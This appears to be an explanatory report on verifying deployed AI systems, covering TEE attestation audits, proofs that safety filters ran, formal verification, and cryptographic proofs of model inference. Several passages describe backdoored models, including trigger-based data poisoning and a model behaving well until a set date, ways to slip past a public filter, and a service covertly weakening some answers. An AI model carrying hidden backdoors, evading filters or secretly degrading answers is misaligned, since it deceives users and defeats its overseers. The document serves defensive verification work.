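Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 problems before the launch, partly fixed four and left eight less serious ones open, according to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026). In one of the open problems, the hash of Meta's private files, such as prompts, covers their contents but not their names. An insider could therefore change the system's behaviour without changing the hash, by renaming files so that the system applies its instructions for short conversations to long ones. The audit's summary lists this flaw as fixed, but its detailed results do not. Meta replied that these files cannot contain code that runs unmeasured, and that its internal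 controls make the attack harder.

Reproducibility is one of the problems that Meta only partly fixed. At the time of the audit, an engineer could have swapped in a bootloader that compared only the first four bytes of a 32-byte hash. Four bytes have about 4.3 billion possible values, few enough for a computer to find a malicious file whose hash starts with the same four bytes. The altered bootloader would have had its own entry in the public log, but reviewers with only the binary would probably not have spotted the change. Meta now builds its software automatically from recorded sources, but outsiders still could not reproduce the full image when Hess and colleagues checked the fixes.

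Meta has since published more about what it measures. The October 2026 version of *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes a chain that runs from the firmware and kernel to the application, the model and the prompts. Each of these needs an entry in a log kept by Cloudflare. Researchers can examine the binaries, but the model and the prompts stay private, so outsiders can see from the log when Meta changes them but not what it changed.

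The audit found no sign that Meta could read users' messages during processing, and Trail of Bits attributes the problems to how Meta built the system around the TEE, not to the TEE itself. This is only partly reassuring, because Meta has large security teams and was expecting an inspection, and Trail of Bits thinks other companies are likely to make the same mistakes.

Its main advice is that a system should either measure a piece of data or treat it as hostile. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture can measure more data even after the machine has started. It hashes files as programs open them and adds each hash to a protected register. The verifier then gets a log of individual files and can, for instance, reject a library with a known flaw. The verifier also has to judge every entry, so developers have a reason to leave out software that the service doesn't need.

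Gloria Z warns against hashing a model too early in the loading process. If the server hashes the weights and then quantises them, the hash identifies the original weights rather than the quantised weights that the server runs.

### Proving that a safety filter ran

A developer can keep most of its system secret while making one part public and proving that this part ran. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to the safety filters on AI agents, systems in which a language model plans tasks and uses software tools.

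A public program containing the filter starts inside a TEE, and the hardware measures it. The program loads the developer's private agent and controls all of the agent's inputs and outputs, including its use of tools. For each response, the program obtains an attestation covering the question and the response, much as PAL\*M does for a single answer. A valid attestation proves that this exact filter program was running when the agent produced the response. Unlike in Schnabl and colleagues' protocol, the developer can change the agent without repeating an audit.

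Jin and colleagues tested the design on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. They altered the filter's code, the attestation or the response 210 times, and the check detected every change. With a filter for harmful content, an average response took about 3.5 seconds instead of 2.5, including a tenth of a second for the attestation. Individual steps took 25% to 38% longer than outside the TEE, with an average of 34% according to the paper. The server's hourly price rose from about one cent to 19 cents, or 18.5 times as much, mainly because the enclave keeps all its software in memory and needs a larger machine.

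Jin and colleagues warn that nobody should advertise such a proof as a proof of safety. In their tests, the filter caught only 54% of the unsafe content, and 41% of what it flagged was safe. Because the filter is public, a dishonest developer can practise beating a copy of it. Since the agent loads after the measurement, a flaw in the public program might let the agent run commands inside the TEE and avoid the filter. To reduce this last risk, they suggest limiting the private part to written instructions, which cannot run as code.

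Their prototype also relies on two models that ran outside the TEE. One was Llama Guard 3, a language model that made the filter's decisions and that the program reached through another company's API. The other was the agent's own model, GPT-5.1. The attestation shows which model the program requested, but not which model answered. Jin and colleagues leave users to decide whether to trust the API provider about that. A developer could avoid the problem for the filter by running Llama Guard 3 on a GPU in confidential mode.

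### What a mathematical proof can cover

Testing a filter program or a loader covers only the inputs that someone thought to try. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets a written specification for every possible input. Another program checks each step of the proof, so the verifier can accept a proof from someone it distrusts, provided it trusts the checker and agrees with the specification.

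The method suits small pieces of system software, because people can state exactly what they must do. In 2009 researchers completed such a proof for seL4, an operating system kernel of roughly 10,000 lines. A rule such as "the loader never uses weights before checking their hash" is also precise enough to prove. The method also works for the message protocols behind attestation, as Chantasantitam and colleagues showed for PAL\*M.

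Most software inside a confidential virtual machine is far larger and has no such proof. *AViD Workshop 2026* cites Anthropic's report that its Mythos model found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system. A hospital should therefore assume that the software named in an attestation still has undiscovered flaws, even if the developer and reviewers were careful.

A language model is harder to verify because its behaviour comes from its weights, and nobody knows how to write a specification for what the weights should do. The model's code is mostly ordinary arithmetic, and a proof could show that the server does this arithmetic correctly.

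In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark described a small case where formal proof works. A neural network learned to add numbers, and an automated tool turned what it had learned into a Python program. A proof tool called Dafny then showed that the program adds any numbers correctly, not just those in the training data. This was possible because addition has an exact definition, which a property like "refuses to help with weapons" lacks, since the same chemistry answer may help a student or an attacker. The proof is also about the Python program, so it applies to the network only if the two behave identically.

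Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that some of these limits are fundamental. Young reports a proof that even simplified forms of the problem of a system verifying the meaning of its own behaviour are NP-complete, meaning no known method solves every case efficiently. The limit is weaker in practice, because engineers can often choose designs that avoid the hardest cases.

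### The dispute over provable safety

Some researchers want to prove much more than the security of a loader. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence is to build systems that provably meet human requirements. They don't expect people to understand how every such system works, but even an inscrutable AI could be required to supply a proof that an action is safe before anyone carries it out. They expect AI to make these proofs much easier to write.

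Andrew Dickson disputes this in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). A proof is about symbols, so its conclusion holds in the real world only as far as the symbols describe the world correctly. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. This showed that the program was free of certain internal faults, but it could not guarantee the landing. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk.

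Dickson's second argument is that the most serious dangers are too complex to describe. To prove that a DNA sequence cannot harm anyone, a researcher would need an accurate model of the human body. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has around 36 trillion cells. Even with a good model, the researcher would also need detailed measurements of a real body as a starting point.

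One reader objected that Dickson had picked an unreasonably ambitious target. The proposals include narrower guarantees, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens. In the LessWrong discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro argued that engineers do not have to verify every possible program, because they can design new systems so that proofs are feasible. Asked whether this meant proving that something like a human brain would always act safely, Omohundro described the more limited aim of protecting infrastructure, through software without security holes and hardware that does not leak its keys.

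Another participant in that discussion explained that a programmer can prove that a program does what its specification requires, but that proving it never harms anything else is much harder. A series of innocent-looking requests might trigger an unknown bug in someone else's server, so the specification would have to describe every system that the program might reach.

AI has changed part of this dispute since 2024. Dickson expected AI to help too late to matter. Omohundro cited experts who thought AI would prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and AI systems have since solved famous open problems. Proofs about software should therefore become cheaper. At the May 2026 workshop, Adam Chlipala of MIT discussed how cheaper formal verification could help eliminate flaws in software and hardware. For a loader or a filter program, where the specification is clear and labour was the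 main obstacle, cheaper proofs support Tegmark and Omohundro's position.

It does much less to answer Dickson's main objection, because a better theorem prover cannot supply a missing definition of harm. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, takes a similar view. It supports using AI to write verified software but does not accept this as a substitute for other AI safety work.

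Attestation mostly needs the narrower kind of proof. The hospital would benefit from knowing that the loader always hashes the weights and that no answer bypasses the filter, and engineers can state both rules exactly. Proving them would make the link between the January audit and the running system more reliable, but it would not show that the audited model gives good medical advice.

### What inspecting the weights can miss

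An auditor with access to the weights could try to analyse them directly, starting by checking that the file contains only numbers. Hess and colleagues found that WhatsApp's servers loaded models in a common format that can also carry program code, and they warned that attackers can disguise such code well enough to get past reviewers. Meta switched to software that does not accept the format.

A model's weights are much harder to read than code. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can give certain simple kinds of model a backdoor that no efficient inspection of the weights can detect. Inspection may still expose accidental faults and clumsy backdoors, but an auditor who finds nothing cannot rule out a skilfully hidden one.

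Evidence about how the developer made the model can help rule out hidden changes that inspecting the weights would miss. If an attested program carried out the training, the auditor can review that program and its data instead of searching billions of weights. The evidence has to include the starting weights and the random numbers used in training, because a trainer who chooses them could use them to hide a backdoor. The TEE can generate the random numbers itself so that the trainer cannot choose them.

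The auditor would still have to examine the data. If someone has added examples that teach the model to respond to a secret trigger, training as specified will produce the backdoor, and the attestation will correctly show that the approved program ran on the approved data. Reviewing trillions of tokens is a large job, but the auditor can at least read and search text. Attested training does not yet extend to frontier models, so their auditors have to rely on the developer's own records.

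## Keeping a guarantee valid as time passes

A training record, a test score and a code review all describe a system as it was when someone examined it. In June, the hospital has to reason from the January audit to the present, usually in three steps:

1. The auditor established property P for system S.
2. S has not changed.
3. Therefore P still holds.

Attestation provides evidence for the second step, but the conclusion follows only if P depends solely on S. This is true of some properties but not all.

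A guarantee about a fixed property of the weights stays valid over time. If a file with a given hash held 70 billion parameters in January, a file with the same hash holds 70 billion in June. A guarantee about how the developer made the model also stays valid, because the past does not change. If an attested program trained the weights on dataset D, that stays true however anyone uses them later. People may learn something new about D, for instance that it contains a publisher's books, but the claim about the training remains true.

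Claims about behaviour are less durable. An answer depends on the weights, the system prompt, the filters, the tools the model can use, anything the service remembers from earlier conversations, and the question. Some of these change without any action by the developer. A search tool finds different pages months later, and users discover new ways around refusals. Many services also tell the model today's date, so a model with a backdoor could behave well until a particular day. It will always be true that the system refused 98 of 100 dangerous requests in January, but the hospital wants to know whether it would refuse as many now. The January result supports that only if the model is unchanged and today's questions and operating conditions resemble those in the test.

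### One set of weights, two products

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners, and Claude Fable 5, with extra filters for subjects such as cybersecurity and biology, went to the public. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the two have the same weights, so a hash of the weights could not tell them apart. But they behave differently. Mythos 5 scored 88.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming tasks, and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. A filter intervened in 20.9% of Fable's attempts, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, finished the task.

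The system prompt also affected the new model's behavior. The model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models, and Anthropic largely corrected this by updating the system prompt on claude.ai, its chat website. A hospital using the same weights through the API, with its own system prompt, would not automatically get the correction.

When Fable's cybersecurity and biology filters switch a user to another model, they notify the user in the app. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Fable's safeguards affect under 5% of sessions. At launch, Fable also had a filter that gave no notice, which looked for requests to help build frontier AI models, such as work on large-scale training systems. Willison (2026) reproduced the original system card passage about this filter, which Anthropic has since replaced. According to that passage,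 when the filter triggered, the service would deliberately weaken Fable's answer. It could do this by changing the prompt, adding a steering vector (a list of numbers that shifts the model's internal activations), or using a small set of extra trained weights.

Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers objected within hours that users could receive a deliberately poor answer without knowing it. Anthropic apologised, and by June 11 it had replaced the hidden measure and revised the system card. The apps now send affected requests to an Opus model and notify the user. The main API blocks them and returns a reason, unless the customer has chosen to have another model answer.

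None of the three methods requires any change to the main weights file. An attestation of the weights alone would have matched before, during and after the period of hidden weakening. An attestation of the whole system would have shown a change only when Anthropic replaced the measure, because the hidden rule had been part of the system from the start. A verifier could learn about the rule only by reading the code or the system card.

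Anthropic disclosed the rule, but another company might not. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* warns that a company could apply a hidden rule to a single political party or a single person, and that outsiders would find this very hard to detect. It proposes that companies publish "system specs" describing how the whole system behaves, with third-party verification added later. Attestation could support these specs if the measurement covered every rule that can alter an answer and an auditor had read those rules.

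The system around Fable's weights kept changing. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a retrained filter that cut biology-related switches to another model by about 85% in the company's tests. By then the switched questions went to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. The system card had said only that they would go to the most recent Opus model. If a settings file contains only that description, its hash stays the same when a new Opus model arrives, even though some users start getting answers from a different model. The file should list the hash of every model the service can call. The problem extends beyond Fable 5, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes November's versions as one underlying model with different safeguards.

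### Changes after the machine starts

Even if the measurement covers the whole system, the processor takes it when the confidential virtual machine starts, and the machine may then run for weeks. Gloria Z warns that an attacker who takes over the kernel during that time could alter programs, replace libraries or change settings. A program's presence in the launch measurement also does not prove that the machine ever ran it.

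A fresh nonce shows only that the processor signed the report recently. The processor signs the values already in its registers and does not hash the machine's memory again. If an attacker changed the running software without adding anything to those registers, a new report would contain the same register values as one from the day the machine started.

Repeated attestation still helps by showing whether the service has moved to a machine with different software, whether the firmware is still up to date, and whether the software has recorded any new files in the registers. Regular restarts help more because they wipe changes that exist only in memory and force the processor to measure the software again, so an attacker has to break in again each time. A system such as EVOLVE, which monitors a program's memory as it runs, could cover the time between restarts, but it does not yet work for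 language models.

The weights need separate protection because the machine loads them after the launch measurement, from a disk that the operator may control. As with the datasets in PAL\*M, the operator could swap a file after the software has checked it. In February 2026 the hosting company Tinfoil published Modelwrap, which closes this gap by checking every read from the disk. Tinfoil (2026) describes three stages:

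1. Modelwrap packs one exact version of the model into a read-only disk image. It divides the image into blocks of four kilobytes and computes the root of their hash tree.
2. The operator adds the root hash to the kernel's command line, a list of settings that the kernel receives when it starts. The launch measurement covers this line, so it identifies the weights before the machine has read any of them.
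3. Whenever the serving software reads a block, a part of Linux called dm-verity hashes it and follows the tree up to the root. If the result differs from the root hash in the command line, the read fails.

Android phones have protected their system files in this way since 2013. The serving software needs no changes, so Tinfoil can use standard programs.

The hash tree adds about 0.8% to the model's size, because each block of 4,096 bytes needs a 32-byte hash. Preparing the 554-gigabyte model Kimi K2 took 13 minutes and 25 seconds, and the developer has to do this only once per version. Loading a model from a fast disk took about 80% longer with the checks, but the checks do not slow the model's answers once it is in GPU memory. Tinfoil made these measurements on its own product, although the code is open for others to test.

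Anyone can download a public model, run Modelwrap and check that the root hash matches. For a private model, the developer computes the hash, and customers can only see whether it stays the same. This is enough for the hospital if the January auditor recorded the hash.

Modelwrap stops checking the weights once they are in GPU memory. An attacker who could change them there, or take over the kernel that does the checking, would not trigger an error. The server could periodically rehash the weights in memory, and Gan and Ghodsi's GPU hashing would reduce the overhead. But this would only work if the attacker could not tamper with the rehashing program.

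### A signature on each answer

An attestation at the start of a session tells the hospital which system it has connected to. It does not leave a record of which model wrote a particular answer, and the Fable case shows that a service may switch models partway through a task. A signature on each answer can provide that record. Using an attested key, as in Laminator, the program inside the TEE signs each answer together with:

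- the hospital's question and nonce, so that nobody can present the answer as a reply to something else
- the hash of the weights that produced the answer, even if they belong to a fallback model
- the hash of the system prompt, filters, steering vectors and extra weights in use
- a running number, so that gaps show where someone has removed an answer from the record.

If a doctor questions an answer, even years later, the hospital can tell whether it came from the audited system or from a replacement. A signature would also let the hospital check a notice such as "Opus 4.8 answered this".

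Like Modelwrap, these signatures don't detect changes to the weights in memory if the program hashes the weights only when loading them. Detecting such changes requires checking the calculation itself, for example by rerunning a sample of the work on another machine.

On April 2, 2026, Anthropic announced a goal of building a prototype of "provable inference", a way of signing outputs so that they can be traced to specific weights, by September 30. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) explains that sophisticated attackers might one day break in and modify a model after training, either to sabotage the company's work or to make the model serve their own aims. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) treats items on the company's safety roadmap, such as this one, as public goals rather than hard commitments.

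In October the company reported that its prototype had met this goal. It now calls the project "inference verification" because it sees several ways to protect its token stream and considers the old name too narrow.

The prototype is evidence that a large developer can check outputs at production scale. The hospital cannot use it yet, because Anthropic has not explained in the update how it works and has not announced a way for customers to check its signatures. Even if customers could check them, the signatures would be independent evidence only if Anthropic could not use the key to sign whatever it liked.

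### Which updates need a new test

A useful scheme has to allow updates, because a developer that could never change its system would have to leave security flaws unfixed. After each update, the verifier has to decide which earlier results still apply.

Quantisation changes nearly every weight, usually by a small amount. In Schnabl and colleagues' tests, the four-bit model scored at least six points lower on MMLU than the 16-bit version, a large enough gap to justify repeating an auditor's tests after quantisation. An auditor who expects quantisation can test both versions in January and approve both hashes. The developer can then switch between them freely.

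A new system prompt also calls for new behavioural tests, since one added line lowered a score in the Claude Code episode. Prompt changes can also improve results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the next Fable model, reports that safety instructions in the claude.ai prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests in tests.

Whether an old safety result still holds after a filter changes depends on whether the filter became stricter or looser. Suppose the developer keeps the old filter and adds a second, so that an answer has to pass both. Any answer that reaches the user would also have passed the old filter, so the rate of dangerous answers cannot rise. The old result is then still an upper limit on failures, provided that a blocked question gets a fixed refusal. If blocked questions go to another model, as with Fable, the auditor has to test that model too. A looser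 filter always needs a new test, because it lets through answers that the old one stopped. Before releasing its August update, Anthropic checked that the new filter would still generally catch harmful biology requests.

A model needs the fullest retest after fine-tuning, because fine-tuning can change its responses to any question, including questions unrelated to the new training data. The old score puts no limit on the possible size of the change.

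Evidence about capability sometimes carries over from one model to another better than evidence about behaviour. If a strong model cannot do something dangerous, a weaker one probably cannot do it either. Anthropic relied on this reasoning when it judged that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 could not automate the work of its research teams. It could not use the same reasoning for Mythos 5, which was more capable than any model before it, so it assessed that model directly. The reasoning also fails for refusals, because a weaker model may be more willing to help with a dangerous request.

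A signed update record can keep track of all this. For each new version it would list:

- the hashes of the old and new versions, and of every component that changed
- an attested proof of the change, such as PAL\*M's proof that quantising one model produced another
- each earlier claim, with the version on which the auditor tested it
- the tests repeated on the new version, and their results
- a date after which each claim needs renewing.

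The hardware can sign the proof of what changed, but it cannot determine whether an old result still applies. The auditor should make and sign that judgment, because the developer has an interest in avoiding new tests. The auditor should write "version 1 refused 98 of 100 requests, and nobody has tested version 2" instead of attaching the old score to the new version. Anthropic followed a similar practice for some of its biology evaluations, which it ran on an earlier version of the model without safety training. It disclosed in the system card that it had not directly compared that version with the final one but expected their relevant capabilities to be broadly similar, so readers can decide how much weight to give that assumption.

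Small changes can also add up. If the auditor allows each update to lose one percentage point compared with the previous version, ten updates could lose ten points without breaking the rule. Comparing every version with the January original prevents this.

### Expiry and revocation

Evidence can become unreliable even though the AI system has not changed. Suppose Intel announces that a flaw in its firmware lets an attacker steal a processor's signing key. Gloria Z argues that once a flaw is known and a patch exists, verifiers should immediately treat machines with the old firmware as insecure. A hospital could then lose the service until the operator installs the patch. The hospital and the operator can agree in advance on a short grace period for low-risk uses and none for sensitive ones.

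A verifier can also miss the announcement, but expiry dates limit the damage. If an auditor's statement about a server lasts only 24 hours, and renewing it requires a fresh attestation with current firmware, a vulnerable server loses its approval within a day even if the hospital never hears about the flaw.

A firmware patch changes the firmware's measurement, so verifiers need a new reference value. It does not normally change how the model behaves, so the patch alone gives the auditor no reason to repeat the behavioural tests. If an attacker has extracted a chip's root secret, as researchers did with AMD's Milan processors, a patch may not be enough, and the safe response is to stop trusting that chip.

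Older evidence is a harder problem because the flaw existed before anyone announced it. A thief who steals a key in June can sign a false report dated January, but cannot secretly add it to the January entries of a transparency log. If the genuine report was logged in January, the hospital only has to worry about attackers who knew of the flaw by then.

If doubt remains, the developer can produce the evidence again on a patched machine. Hashing the weights takes minutes or hours, and many tests take less than a day, but repeating a training run could take months. Claims about how the developer made the model are therefore the hardest to restore after a hardware flaw, although they remain valid after most updates.

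### Six months in the life of one system

In this invented example, an auditor examines a model with 70 billion parameters in January. Attested records show that the developer trained it only on dataset D, and the auditor confirms that every answer passes through a filter. The system refuses 98 of 100 dangerous requests. The developer then makes three changes, each with a signed update record:

- In February it quantises the model without using any more data. The auditor repeats the test, and the system refuses 95 requests.
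- In March it introduces a system prompt that asks for shorter answers. The system refuses 96.
- In May it fine-tunes the model on hospital letters, and nobody repeats the test.

In June, Intel announces the firmware flaw.

| Claim | January: audit | February: quantisation | March: new system prompt | May: fine-tuning | June: firmware flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model has 70 billion parameters | Established | Survives | Survives | Survives | Needs a recount on a patched machine |
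| The developer trained it only on D | Established | Survives | Survives | No longer true | No longer true |
| Its weights derive from the audited model | True from the start | Survives through the update record | Survives | Survives through the update record | In doubt, unless dated log entries settle it |
| Every answer passes through the filter | Established | Survives | Survives | Survives | Suspended until a new attestation |
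| The system refuses nearly all dangerous requests | 98 of 100 | 95 of 100 in a new test | 96 of 100 in a new test | Unknown | Unknown |
| The server runs the latest recorded version | Attested | Needs a new attestation | Needs a new attestation | Needs a new attestation | Suspended until a new attestation |

The three scores do not show that quantisation made the system less safe, since chance alone could easily produce a difference between 98 and 95. The auditor would need about 600 questions for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 5%. An auditor who expects frequent updates should therefore prepare a large test at the start.

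After the operator installs the patch, the hospital can request a new attestation. It will confirm that the server runs the May version with the same filter, but the latest refusal score is for the March version. The hospital can request a new test of the May version or ask the developer to restore the March version. Restoring it would make the old hash match again, and the March score would apply to the system in use, as long as the hospital still trusts the evidence from the unpatched machine.

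## Checking a model's computations without trusting the chip

The firmware flaw in June cast doubt on every signature from the hospital's server. A verifier can check the model's calculation directly instead of relying on those signatures. The developer can supply a mathematical proof that the calculation is correct, let the verifier inspect random pieces of it, or record enough for someone else to rerun it.

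### Proving the whole calculation

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs. To prove that the January model wrote an answer, the developer first publishes a commitment to the weights. Software then rewrites the model's calculation as a long list of equations between whole numbers. The developer commits to every number computed between the question and the answer, and proves that these numbers satisfy the equations. The verifier needs the commitment, the question, the answer and the proof, but not the weights.

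*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the main techniques for checking a model's computations without trusting the chip. Running a language model mostly involves multiplying matrices, which comes down to computing very large sums. The sumcheck protocol lets a verifier confirm such a sum without adding it up. Suppose the developer claims that four secret numbers, 3, 5, 2 and 7, add up to 17. The developer arranges them in a square, with 3 and 5 in row 0 and 2 and 7 in row 1, and extends each column in a straight line to further rows. Row 4, for example, contains −1 and 13. The developer extends the rows to further columns in the same way.

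1. The developer sends a formula for the sum of row r, which is 8 + r. The verifier checks that rows 0 and 1 give 8 and 9, which add up to 17.
2. The verifier picks a row at random, say row 4. The formula gives its sum as 12.
3. The developer sends a formula for the number in column c of row 4, which is −1 + 14c. The verifier checks that columns 0 and 1 give −1 and 13, which add up to 12.
4. The verifier picks a column at random, say column 3. The formula gives 41, and the developer proves that this one value agrees with the commitment.

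A developer who claimed a total of 18 would need a false formula in the first step, such as 8 + 2r. The true and false formulas agree only at row 0. If the verifier picks any other row, the developer has to defend a false sum for that row, and the final check will almost certainly expose it. Real systems choose from so many possible values that a developer is very unlikely to cheat successfully by luck. Each round halves the number of terms left to sum, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. The developer can also replace the verifier's random choices with hashes of everything sent so far, which turns the exchange into a single file that anyone can check later.

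Some steps, such as rounding, are awkward to write as sums. For these steps, the two parties agree on a table of all valid input-output pairs, and the developer proves that every pair in the calculation appears in the table.

The equations work on whole numbers, while GPUs normally use floating-point numbers, which they round after each operation. The developer therefore has to convert the model to an integer version and serve that version to customers. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) keeps only the remainder after dividing each number by the prime 2,130,706,433. A dishonest developer might therefore swap 5 for 2,130,706,438, which leaves the same remainder. *Sable* prevents this by limiting the size of every quantity in the equations.

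### How fast proofs have become

In 2024 a system called zkLLM took more than 13 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. Newer systems handle larger models much faster:

| System | Model | Test | Tokens per second | Hides the weights? | Source of figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-13B | 2,048 tokens in 803 seconds on an A100 GPU | 2.6 | Yes | Xia and colleagues |
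| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on an RTX PRO 6000 | 44 | No | Solberg |
| Sable | Qwen3-32B | 4,096 tokens in 121.8 seconds on an RTX PRO 6000 | 34 | No | Solberg |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | Batches of 24 passages of 1,024 tokens on an H100 | 111 | Yes | Solberg |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B | One request at a time on an H100 | 53 | Yes, according to the company | Xia and colleagues |

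Llama 4 Maverick has about 400 billion parameters but uses only 16 billion of them for each token, which helps explain FlashProve's speed.

The first four rows are measurements from research systems, and the code for Sable and FlashProve is public. Attestable's figure comes from the company's own blog post. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the company calls the post's benchmarks alpha results and describes a temporary limit of 16,000 tokens.

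Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve in November, a few weeks after the company reported on its internal prototype. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a text as its own software takes to compute it, and proving 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. That is too expensive for proving every answer in a cheap chat service, but a hospital could afford to prove an answer that a doctor has questioned.

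A Sable proof covers every token of the reply, where the reply stops, and any random choices between tokens, whereas a FlashProve proof by default checks only one token, the model's top choice after a passage of 1,024 tokens. FlashProve can also check every token of a stored reply, but to a looser standard. Neither default would give the hospital everything it wants, because Sable does not hide the weights and FlashProve checks only one token.

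Each Sable proof reveals some values from the calculation, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak the weights of a private model. Sable is therefore meant for models whose weights are already public. Its proof for 4,096 tokens is about 135 megabytes, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core. FlashProve's proofs are about 19 megabytes each. Its designers used the proof checker Lean to verify the protocol's security, including its secrecy, but only tested the programs that implement it.

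Converting to whole numbers can also change the model's answers. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picked the same top token as the original at 86.3% of positions. FlashProve's version differed from the original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. These differences do not necessarily make a model worse. Sable's versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics. As with quantisation, the auditor would still have to repeat the January refusal test on the new version.

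Proofs of training remain much further from practical use. Xia and colleagues cite a system that takes two to four minutes to prove one step of fine-tuning, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Instead of proving each step, *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves that the finished model reaches a claimed result on inputs chosen by an auditor, so the computation needed does not grow with the length of the training run. For a model with 13 billion parameters and a 512-token input, proving the operations the system covers took about 131 seconds. The proof does not show which data the developer used to train the model.

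A proof remains convincing even if the developer owns the chips and has extracted every key in them. The verifier has to trust the cryptography and the checking software, and needs the correct commitment from the January auditor. The developer still sees every question, so proofs keep the model private but not the auditor's secret tests or the hospital's patient data.

### Opening random parts of the calculation

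Proving every step is expensive, so Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, check only a few. A trusted party first commits to the model's weights with a tree of hashes. For each question, the check then works as follows:

1. The developer runs the model and records all its activations as an execution trace. The developer then sends the answer together with the root hash of a tree built over the trace.
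2. The verifier sends a random number, which selects one number in the output, one of the numbers that fed into it from the layer before, and so on back to the question.
3. The developer reveals the selected activations, the activations that fed into them, and the weights that connect them, with enough hashes to show that all of these match the commitments.
4. The verifier repeats the arithmetic at each point on the path and rejects the answer if any result is wrong.

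The developer has to commit to the whole trace before learning which path the verifier will inspect. The path has to run all the way back to the question because related models often behave almost identically in their early layers, so a check at a single random point could land there and miss a substitution.

To test whether checking the paths would detect a different model, Anchuri and colleagues measured the gap between each claimed activation and the value the committed weights would give. An honest trace has a gap of zero, apart from rounding. They trained two copies of ResNet-18, a small image classifier, one to tell dogs from cats and the other dogs from squirrels. On pictures of dogs, which both classifiers recognised, the average gap along a path was never below 0.070 in 176,100 random paths. They then compared the chat version of Llama-2-7B with its base version on 25 pieces of text.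 The smallest gap was about 0.013, in the first layers, and the average rose to 0.267 in the last block of layers.

With this method, committing to the trace of Llama-2-7B took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove the same model on the same machine. Checking took 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for zkLLM. The proof was larger, at about 3.4 megabytes compared with zkLLM's 183 kilobytes.

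This faster method gives a weaker guarantee, which Anchuri and colleagues call other-model soundness. It covers a developer who runs a substantially different model and honestly commits to that model's trace. A more determined developer might forge the trace. The researchers tried to do this for Llama-2-7B by adjusting the activations to fit the desired output, and across about 3.5 million paths the average gap never fell below 0.373. These results cover only the attacks they tried, and the researchers leave protection against arbitrary cheating in language models as an open problem.

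A single path is also unlikely to catch a small change. If a developer alters one activation in a layer of 4,096, a random path has only a 1 in 4,096 chance of passing through it. The verifier would need about 12,300 independent paths for a 95% chance of finding it. The method is therefore more useful to a hospital that suspects its supplier of routinely running a cheaper model than to one that fears a carefully targeted change.

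Each proof also reveals some of the weights, so anyone who collects enough proofs can reconstruct much of the model. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to solve this problem by combining random checks with zero-knowledge proofs. The developer serves the model in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, with no need for an integer version, then commits to the trace and proves only that randomly selected parts are correct to within a rounding tolerance.

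Under FlashProve-Next's default settings, a developer could skip almost half the computation, or replace almost half the tokens, and still pass. Song chose these settings to catch wholesale substitution. Lowering this limit to 10% would take 2,073 samples instead of 315, and about 6.6 times as much work. Even a proof with 153 samples took 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and Song has not yet finished proving that this faster version keeps everything secret. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) tried sampled proofs on a much larger model, Llama-2-70B, but in a single run.

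### Running the answer again

If someone the verifier trusts has the model's weights, they can check a computation by repeating it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) presents a design that does this. The developer's system logs every question and answer, the model version, and the seed, a number that determines the random choices between tokens. A separate server picks a random sample from the log and checks each sampled answer against its own copy of the model.

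The second run takes less work than the first. A model normally writes one token at a time, but the checking server already has the whole answer and can process all its tokens together. Rinberg and colleagues say this typically gives three to ten times the throughput. Checking 1% of answers should therefore add well under 1% to the developer's computing costs.

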